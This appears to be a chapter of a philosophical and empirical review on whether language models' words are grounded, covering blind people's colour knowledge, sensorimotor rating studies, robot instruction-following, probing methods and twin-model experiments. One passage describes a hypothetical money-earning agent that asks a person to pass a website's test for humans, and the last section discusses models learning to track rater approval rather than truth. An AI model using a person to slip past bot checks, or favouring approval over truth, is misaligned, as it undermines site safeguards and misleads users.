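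- Nothing can think unless it has, or once had, senses.
- A word has no meaning for a system unless the system links it to perception or action.
- A system can't have concepts like a person's unless it has had similar sensory experience.

These claims need different evidence. A being that did arithmetic without any senses would refute the claim that thought requires senses, but its concept of a lemon might still be very different from a human's.

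### Thinking without senses

A common argument that language models can't genuinely think has two premises: they have no senses, and genuine thought requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) mainly attacks the second premise. He imagines "pure thinkers", beings that can think but have never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers prefers the example of an AI system with no inputs at all, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

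Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that we should treat what seems conceivable as possible unless we find a specific reason not to. One of the most likely reasons he considers is that all concepts might be partly made of sensory representations. He replies that this is plausible for *red* but much less so for *two*, and that a discovery about human concepts wouldn't settle what concepts other beings could have. Another, suggested by Putnam's Twin Earth, is that thinking about something might require a connection to it. Chalmers finds this plausible for *water* but not for *plus*.

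Critics can reject the first step. When they try to imagine the arithmetical system, they may picture only a machine rearranging numerals, with nothing that makes the numerals stand for numbers rather than houses on a street. Chalmers doesn't offer a theory of what would make them stand for numbers. But the same question arises for people's concept of *two*. If that concept refers to the number because it has the right role in arithmetic, a concept in a system without senses could refer to it for the same reason.

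A pure thinker has no input, so it couldn't think about much outside itself. It could wonder whether something causes its thoughts, but it probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water in particular. Chalmers also describes a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces language but has no other senses. After reading that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it could think about Obama, much as a newspaper reader does. It would still lack a full concept of *red* or *loud*, and arguably of walking or dancing. If language models can think, which Chalmers doesn't claim, he expects text-only models to lack full versions of the same concepts.

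### What blind people know about colour

If every word needed its own link to perception, people blind from birth couldn't know what "yellow" means. John Locke thought such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but believe the word described the flowers' texture.

Locke seems to have been wrong. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, cite earlier findings that blind adults judge orange and red to be similar to each other and different from blue and green. Even young blind children understand that colours belong to physical things and that people perceive them only with their eyes. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes a later study in which blind people, like sighted people, understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour.

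Kim and colleagues looked for the limits of this knowledge. They gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also scored how consistently the sighted group put each property into words, with a higher score for fewer words and more agreement:

| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people describe it |
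|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest part of appearance to describe. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. Only sighted people made piles such as a pink one of pigs and flamingos. Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer appearance from the kind of animal. For example, they treated bats like mammals when sorting by texture and like birds when sorting by shape. This works badly for colour, because knowing that an animal is a mammal is little help in working out whether it is pink.

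Researchers disagree about how much ordinary language helps blind people learn the colours of animals. Replying to Kim and colleagues in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that language doesn't convey animals' typical colours. But in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which patterns in language predicted how people matched animals to colours, and did so more accurately for blind people than for sighted people.

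People can infer colour more easily when it serves a purpose. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours man-made objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. On average, a blind person's guesses correlated at 0.59 with the sighted reference group's, and a sighted person's at 0.72. Blind people explained, for instance, that colours in a fairy-tale book grab a child's attention.

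Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its guesses correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. To explain its guess about instruction manuals, it wrote that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. A text-only model can't have seen any manuals, so this example shows that a model can have useful information about colour and still imitate a sighted person when it explains itself.

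Evidence from blindness counts strongly against the idea that each word needs a link to the sense that perceives what it describes. Sight still helps, as Campbell and colleagues found when 36 blind toddlers said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted toddlers with vocabularies of the same size. But blind people have other senses to build on, as Harnad points out, so their knowledge of colour doesn't show that a system with no senses could have meaningful words.

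### Ratings of 4,442 words

Text-only language models are a more extreme case than blindness because they lack all the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested where such models' concepts differ most from people's.

Xu and colleagues used two collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on properties such as how positive, how exciting, and how easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words. The researchers asked each of four models for the same ratings four times. They treated GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as text-only models, and GPT-4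 and Google's Gemini as models with visual training.

The researchers first asked the models how strongly "you" experience a thing, and the models answered that they had no body. The researchers then asked how strongly "human beings" experience it.

People don't agree perfectly with one another about such ratings, so a model shouldn't have to agree perfectly with them either. The table counts the ratings on which a model's agreement with individual people was not detectably lower than people's agreement with each other:

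| Kind of rating | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models matched people best on questions that didn't mention the body, less well on those about the senses, and worst on those about actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may do worst on actions because people write less about how they move, or because action concepts depend more on having a body. Training on more text about movement could distinguish these explanations, since it should close the gap if the first is right.

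The drop from the senses to actions is clearer in some results than in others. In Xu and colleagues' representational similarity analysis, OpenAI's two models matched people only 0.01 to 0.03 less closely on sensory ratings than on non-sensorimotor ratings, but at least 0.20 less closely on action ratings. Google's models matched people more than 0.20 less closely on both, with no significant difference between sensory and action ratings. The correlations for different kinds of rating also overlap. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm, but at 0.63 for how much control a word makes people feel, which is a non-sensorimotor rating.

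These results support the claim that human-like concepts need sensory experience, or at least that the models' training text had not made up for the lack of it. They are less relevant to whether a model's words have meaning. How strongly people experience thunder through hearing is a fact about people, and a deaf person could report it correctly. A model that gets such facts wrong lacks some knowledge about people, but when it uses the word "thunder", the word might still refer to thunder.

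### Was it the pictures?

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, and Xu and colleagues found that its advantage was largest for the ratings most closely tied to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of a rating's association with vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

This is better evidence for the value of images than a higher overall score would be, because a general improvement wouldn't necessarily favour vision. But the models in each pair also differ in other ways, including their training text and probably their size and post-training, and the companies haven't published the details. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. GPT-4 may not belong in the visual group, because Xu and colleagues collected its ratings in May and June 2023, and Hauptman and colleagues describe a version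 from June 2023 as trained exclusively on text.

Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and they take this as support for their conclusions. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so something other than images may explain much of GPT-4's lead.

In a March 2026 follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini, which can take images as input. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things through sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's own ratings, so the ability to process images doesn't guarantee human-like visual ratings. The researchers then trained the model further on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words, without any new images. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the match between the model's pattern of similarities and people's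 rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

The training also helped with some things it hadn't covered. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, which suggests that the model partly learned how to do the rating task.

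Wu and colleagues describe the result as a move towards more "embodied, grounded patterns". But the model learned from numbers that people had written down, without seeing or touching anything new. So a close match to human ratings isn't good evidence of sensorimotor grounding, and differences in post-training could have produced part of GPT-4's lead.

A cleaner experiment would train two models of the same size on the same text, giving one pictures and the other detailed written descriptions of those pictures. The descriptions are needed because pictures may help simply by adding facts that the text left out. Chalmers suggests that such added information might explain the small advantage that the version of GPT-4 with vision had on some exams.

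### What comes to mind without asking

A rating task specifies which property the model should think about. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models bring up by themselves. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: perception and movement, emotion and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. For each category, the researchers checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the models.

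The models' responses usually didn't match people's. The average correlation with people's responses was at most 0.37 for any model, whereas two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

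Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations. The figures of 0.97 and 0.91 also describe agreement between groups, in which individual habits average out. The researchers asked one model ten times, which may be more like asking one person ten times than asking a group of people.

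The models did much better when the researchers asked for ratings. On 14 properties of 751 nouns, including colour, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside some models that tracked categories such as perception and social life, and amplifying these features made the models list more properties from the matching category. So the models had much of the information and could use it, but they didn't bring it up as people do.

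*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort the foods into groups. Their concept of a banana is organised differently from a sighted person's, but it would be odd to conclude that their word "banana" has no meaning. The models' free answers likewise show that their concepts of justice or art are organised differently from ours.

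### How a network connects a word to a scene

None of these studies shows how a network connects non-text input to words. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built small models in which they could observe this process.

The researchers used transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what is going on, such as "takes book from mother". Each word had two separate tokens, one for notes and one for speech, so the model started with nothing linking the "book" in a scene to the "book" in speech. They trained it only to predict the next token.

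They then measured how much a matching scene helps the model predict a spoken word:

$$G = \ln \frac{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{scene with a book})}{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{scene with something else})}$$

For example, if the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book and 0.05 when it contains a toy, *G* is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the scene makes no difference, *G* is 0. The researchers averaged *G* over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and 99 mismatched scenes for each context.

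Matching scenes helped more than simple counts of which tokens occur together could explain. The connection was concentrated in the network's middle layers and depended on certain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In one example, the scene is a child painting a horse, and the child then says "my favorite animal is the". One head in the seventh layer carries information from "horse" in the scene to the point where the model predicts the next word.

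The notes about the scene are still text, so this first experiment connects one set of tokens to another. Wu and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the notes with images, which they processed with a network that had learned from pictures without any text. The results also held in a newer kind of network that isn't a transformer, but not in LSTMs, an older design that has to compress everything it has read into a running summary. So a network can learn to connect words with images while training only to predict text, if its design lets it look back at the right part of the input.

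In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with transcripts of what people said nearby. When given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned only from these recordings and took no actions, so a learner doesn't need to act in order to match at least some common nouns to pictures.

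### Pixels are inputs too

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Their best evidence that images aren't necessary is Othello-GPT, which never received a picture of a board. They say images aren't sufficient either, because pixels are just another input. A model that takes pixels still needs the right training history for its states to represent dogs and not only patterns of pixels.

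A model can also receive an image or sound and make little use of it. Xie and Alanwar review a test in which the words of a recording contradict the voice. For instance, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult", and the model is asked how old the speaker sounds. Twelve models chose the answer that fitted the words 64% of the time. In their own experiments, Xie and Alanwar showed six models photographs in which they had recoloured familiar objects, such as a purple banana. The models reported the colour in the picture for 64% to 79% of the clear images. They were slightly less likely to answer correctly when the question named the banana instead of calling it "the object".

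So the argument about sufficiency seems right, but it doesn't make images equivalent to text. A caption reports what its writer believes, whereas a photograph depends much less on the photographer's beliefs. For example, text and human raters may both favour the mistaken belief that Viking helmets had horns, but a photograph of a real one in a museum will show none. Images can therefore help training select for the truth where people share a misconception.

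### When a robot ignores its instructions

A robot can go further toward grounding because its actions can fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that attaching a language model to a separate robot controller connects the model's words to the world in any new way. They are more impressed by recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, language, and the robot's joint positions and movements together. Training may therefore preserve some of these models' internal states for helping the robot act successfully.

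Xie and Alanwar's experiments provide a way to test this. They used two models of this kind, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, to control a robot arm in simulated scenes. In some scenes the same objects allowed ten different tasks, so only the instruction identified the right one. In others, each task always came with its own arrangement of objects, so the model could recognise the task without reading anything. The researchers then swapped in the instruction for a different task that was also possible in the scene. This is how often the robot carried out the new instruction:

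| Model | Only the words identified the task in training | The layout also identified it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0% to 1% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% |

In the second kind of scene, OpenVLA-OFT picked up the usual object even when the instruction named another one in full view. It also succeeded at least 97% of the time when the instruction was gibberish. Although it had a camera and an arm, the instruction made almost no difference to what it did. It did follow instructions in the first kind of scene, where the words had mattered during training.

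Coelho Mollo and Millière's account would lead us to expect this. The robot's body didn't connect the word to the object by itself, and the connection appeared where it served a function in training. π0.5 complicates this result, because it completed neither task 42% of the time when the words and the layout conflicted. How far a model ignores words it doesn't need therefore also depends on how it learned.

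Another experiment shows that useful information doesn't always acquire a function. Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA on scenes of the first kind with a coloured square in the corner of every image, which identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The model barely learned to use the square. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, about as often as a model trained without the squares. It could already use the instructions, so training did little to select states that tracked the square.

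These robots also differ from the frog. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on demonstrations, which trained it to move as the demonstrators had. Success affected this training only because the demonstrators had succeeded, much as facts affect pre-training on text only because people often write what is true. A robot that practiced picking up a bowl and sometimes dropped it would learn more directly from the consequences of its mistakes.

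### Grounding without a body

If grounding depends on actions that can succeed or fail, those actions may not need a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as being present in physical space, and grounding as a consistent causal connection between symbols and things outside them. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience.

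They argue that a digital agent could have all four. It needs grounding for motivation, because it has to tell better situations from worse ones. It needs to act and see the results to learn about causes and from experience, but it could do this in a digital environment with consistent rules. They think prediction doesn't need grounding.

Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It can write programs, sell its work and ask a cooperative person to transfer money or pass a website's test for humans. It keeps track of which methods earn the most and adjusts its plans. They accept that such an agent might lack physical intuition, but they don't think intelligence requires it.

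Much of this conclusion follows from their definitions, so someone who counts physical intuition as part of intelligence won't accept it. Their claim about prediction is also disputable. They take the success of language models to prove that a system can predict language without grounding, but this assumes that the models have none. If predicting text well leads a model to develop states about what the text describes, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest it sometimes does, the models' success is evidence against the claim.

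The example is more convincing as a case of grounding than as a theory of intelligence. If the agent thinks it has sold a program and the payment doesn't arrive, its belief is false, and it can discover the mistake by checking its account balance. It doesn't need an eye or a hand to be wrong about this. Its connection to a coconut would be less direct, but it could try to order a crate of coconuts for a customer and learn from the customer's complaint that it had ordered mangoes.

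## What findings about a trained model can and cannot decide

Researchers could watch an agent trade coconuts online for a year and still disagree about whether its words mean anything. Experiments can help if the researchers disagree about what happens inside the agent, but not if they agree about that and use the word "meaning" differently.

### An empirical question or a choice of definition?

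In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argues that the question is mainly empirical. Tests measure a model's performance, but Pavlick thinks the answer depends on its competence, meaning the representations and procedures that produce that performance. Until researchers know how models work inside, they can't say whether models process language as people do.

Pavlick proposes comparing the concepts of a text-only model with those of a model that has also learned from perception. If some mapping between the two sets preserved every concept and relation, any computation with one set could in principle give the same result with the other, and Pavlick would see little reason to think that grounding mattered. In one experiment from Pavlick's laboratory, a linear map connected a text-only language model to an image network trained without language. The language model's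 captions were roughly right. For example, it called a tennis racket a baseball bat.

Someone who thinks "coconut" has to be connected to coconuts can accept all of this, because swapping the bear and the coconut also preserves every relation. Pavlick grants that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about the extent to which grounding is part of what we call "meaning".

Whether training on text alone can produce meaning depends partly on how we define meaning, and our reason for asking can guide that choice. Pavlick asks whether language models can help explain how adults understand language. For that purpose, a difference that never affects what people say or do may not matter. But someone who asks whether a model's warning refers to a particular mushroom needs a definition that includes reference.

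*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 people who had recently published at least twice in natural language processing. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The figure was 67% for models that also had other inputs, such as images. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

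The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two people could agree on every fact about models and still give opposite answers. The even split also depended on who replied. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans were overrepresented. The survey took place several months before ChatGPT came out, so opinions may have changed.

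### What each theory would count as evidence

| Theory | What meaning requires | Evidence for | Evidence against | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | An aim to change what someone believes or does | Altering a state for what the user will believe makes the model reword its answer to fit | The wording doesn't depend on any such state | Internal states and behaviour |
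| Language community | Taking part in a practice of using the word for the thing | The training text comes from people who used the word for the thing, and the model keeps to their use | The text has no such history, like the ants' track | Training history and the world outside the model |
| Conceptual role | States that relate to one another as a person's concepts do | Changing those relations changes the model's inferences in the way the theory predicts | The inferences stay the same | Internal states and behaviour |
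| Selected function | A state that training favoured because it carried information about the thing | The state follows the facts where facts and approval differ | It follows approval instead | Training history and internal states |
| Sensory link | A connection to the thing through perception and action | The system can recognise and handle what it names | It can't, or it has no senses | Behaviour towards objects, and how the system is built |

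Researchers can't fill in the whole table by studying a model's parameters, because two of the theories also depend on the model's history, as Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate with identical models that have different histories. A text-only model fails Harnad's sensory requirement by definition, so experiments can only measure what the model lacks as a result. Findings about internal states bear most directly on intent, conceptual role and selected function, but researchers first need a way to tell what a state represents.

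### When does an activation represent something?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

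Showing that a system's states carry information isn't enough to show that the system uses it correctly. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the left for a cup that is on the right. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that this person's visual states still carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's. A probe trained on those states could learn that left and right are reversed and score 100% while the person kept missing the cup.

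To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would change the activations so that probes become less certain about that property, while leaving information about other properties alone. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, erasing it should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention would have changed something else, and the result wouldn't be evidence about whether the model uses singular and plural.

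To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a mistake the model makes. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a probe suggests that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers change the activation until the probe classifies the word as a noun. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the word.

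In both tests, the probe only stands in for whatever the rest of the network does with the activation. Harding therefore wants the intervention to work for every plausible probe that succeeds. Researchers can approximate this by training several probes. They should also compare any side effects on other properties with those of random changes of the same size.

*Representation in large language models* drops the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. I think the condition is worth keeping for the grounding dispute, because the possibility of error distinguishes content from correlation.

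Harding explicitly sets the grounding problem aside. What counts as a mistake depends on a task the researcher specifies, and the examples concern properties of words, such as being a noun. To apply the same tests to a model's state about coconuts, researchers would have to say what makes that state correct, and the theories in the table differ on this.

### Checking the probe

A probe can score well because of what it learned in its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from a model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always be labelled 12. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising each word's label.

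| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network is hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on the real and control tasks was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0).

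*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels ignore context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the task isn't much like natural language.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe on places it hadn't trained on, so control tasks would also be little help with their map. No probe could predict random coordinates for a new place, so the probe would always score higher on the real task. But it could still have learned from its own training examples where France is.

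Another check is to repeat the analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. In a similar demonstration with language models, a probe on a BERT with random parameters could predict to some extent whether sentences from film reviews were positive. A random network still preserves information about which words are in a sentence, so a probe can learn that "terrible" is a bad sign. Li and colleagues used an untrained version of Othello-GPT for this kind of check.

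Researchers often label a feature by reading the sentences that activate it most strongly, and these labels need checking too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for a common pattern in such sentences. They found one in 80% of cases for a model's own coordinates and 82% for directions chosen at random, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. So a convincing label like "rabbit" doesn't show that the model uses the feature to represent rabbits, though intervening on the feature might.

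### Interventions need a baseline

An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it tests whether an internal state affects the output. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, such as a favourable film review and an unfavourable one. They copy all or part of an internal state from the unfavourable run into the favourable one and measure how far the output moves from "great" towards "terrible". Some methods learn which part to copy. Researchers often take a large effect as a sign that they have isolated the concept, in this case sentiment.

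*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole last state before the output had exactly the same effect as switching the reviews, but copying a single learned direction within that state moved the answer three times as far.

A part can have more effect than the whole because the other parts may work against it. If we split the state into two perpendicular parts, their effects approximately add up:

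$$E_{\text{whole}} \approx E_{\text{part}} + E_{\text{rest}}$$

If copying the whole state has an effect of 1 and copying the direction alone has an effect of 3, the rest of the state must contribute about −2. Copying the direction alone leaves out this opposing influence, so the larger effect doesn't mean the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

The excess came largely from training the method to produce ever larger effects. Most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the effect of switching the inputs. Learned directions also had effects at some places in the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend copying the whole state as the baseline.

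Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot tracks how a user will take its answer. They could copy the chatbot's whole internal state from a conversation in which the user wants advice into one in which the user wants a story. If changing the state along a learned direction altered the wording much more than copying the whole state did, they would have reason to suspect the method.

An intervention is also more informative when researchers predict exactly what it should change. In the Othello experiments, researchers worked out which moves should become legal, which is a harder test than changing the output by a large amount. A failed intervention is also difficult to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing one part of a network may change nothing because other pathways compensate, so a state can matter even if the model performs just as well without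 it.

### Asking a model about a kluben

A simpler approach is to ask the model questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told models about an unknown object, a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. Oka asked them to suggest ideas for a story using kluben, say which inner traits its warmth and elasticity would express if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. ChatGPT-4o then marked the answers out of 60 for qualities such as creativity, coherence, style and "introspection".

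ChatGPT o3 averaged 56.6, and ChatGPT-4o, which graded its own answers with its name removed, averaged 53.4. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B averaged 10.4, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 50.2. Much of that gap could arise without any difference in grounding, because a base model continues text and often doesn't answer questions, though instruction training may well also affect what a model's states represent.

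A model that passes can use a new word coherently after seeing it defined by familiar ones, which shows relational grounding. Passing can't show that the model has connected "kluben" to actual klubens, because none exist. Harnad could accept a perfect score and still say that the familiar words "warm" and "soft" are ungrounded too. A defender of conceptual role could take the same score as support, but would need to know which internal relations produced it.

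Other text tests can be more informative. GPT-3's sums refuted a specific prediction by Bender and Koller, and the rotated worlds helped to rule out memorised answers. But a test can't decide between two theories that predict the same answers. Telling them apart usually requires controlling the model's training data.

### Twin models with and without images

Comparisons like Xu and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are hard to interpret because the models differ in more than their access to images. Researchers can avoid this problem by training two models that differ only in that access.

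Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small models on the captions of between 4,300 and 2.1 million pictures, with or without the pictures. When there were few captions, models that learned single words as labels for pictures were better than text-only models at judging how closely words are related and at predicting features, such as that elephants are large. They were worse at identifying parts of speech and relations such as synonymy. With the most data, the text-only models did as well or better on all these tests. Adding pictures to full captions brought little improvement.

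This suggests that pictures mainly gave the models a head start. But the captions described pictures, so the text-only models learned from unusually visual text. The result also depends on how training combines words and pictures. With the method in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024), the advantage for relatedness and features lasted up to the largest amount of data tested. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) found that images helped text-based models, but not speech-based ones, separate words by meaning.

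Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, matched the two models even more closely by training both on the same text of about ten million words, without pictures. In one model, the vectors for words that label things in pictures started as averages of image features, while in the other, all the vectors started at random. Across nine versions of the experiment, the image-based start always improved knowledge of what objects are like, by 1.3 percentage points on average, but made no consistent difference to grammar.

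A more specific test checked whether models preferred sentences like "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green". The twin that started with image-based vectors for some words scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher. It is unclear whether the improvement came from those words, because they were also the most common ones. After Bylinina adjusted for word frequency, pairs of nouns with and without image-based vectors improved by about the same amount.

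If twin models with and without images did equally well at everything, that would count against the claim that some knowledge of appearance can come only from images. It wouldn't count against Harnad's view, which requires the ability to recognise and handle things. Neither of Bylinina's twin models can recognise a cucumber by sight, although one started with a vector made from pictures of cucumbers.

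### Removing a subject from the text

Researchers can also train two otherwise identical models on different text to test how much a model infers beyond what its text states. To study colour, they could remove every statement that links colours to things or to each other, such as "bananas are yellow", from one model's text, but leave the colour words in other sentences. They would remove the same number of randomly chosen sentences from the other model's text. They would then give both models a few labelled colours and ask them to name others, as Patel and Pavlick did with GPT-3.

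If the twin without the colour statements still did well, it would have learned much of the structure of colour from indirect evidence. That would count against Bender and Koller's premise that form carries too little information. If it did badly, most of the information might lie in the colour statements, or this kind of model might be poor at using the rest.

Filters miss some of the information they are meant to remove. For example, a filter looking for "tomatoes are red" would keep a recipe that says to wait until the tomatoes turn from green to red. Simply counting which words appear near each other in the filtered text would help to show how much obvious information remained. Training Othello-GPT without games that open with C5 was a small experiment of this kind, in a domain where filtering is easy.

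### When the truth and the approved answer differ

Whether training selects for truth or approval is easier to test when raters share a mistake that has an exception. Suppose they believe that every country's capital is its largest city, except in the United States, where they know better:

| Country | Capital | Largest city | Answer the raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris |
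| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | Istanbul |
| United States | Washington | New York | Washington |

Questions about France can't show what a model's internal state tracks, because the correct answer, the answer raters approve and the answer based on size are all the same. For Turkey, the correct answer differs from the approved one, and for the United States, the approved answer differs from the one based on size. Researchers could train one copy of a model on these raters' judgements and another on correct answers, then ask both about countries absent from both training sets. They would also need to find and change the internal state that controls the answers.

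Suppose the copy trained on the raters' judgements answers "Istanbul" because of an internal state that tracks what raters would approve. On the theory of selected function, that state may be working correctly, because training favoured it for tracking approval. But if the model also infers that a capital is where a country's government sits, its word "capital" could still mean capital on a conceptual role theory, in which case its answer about Turkey would be false.
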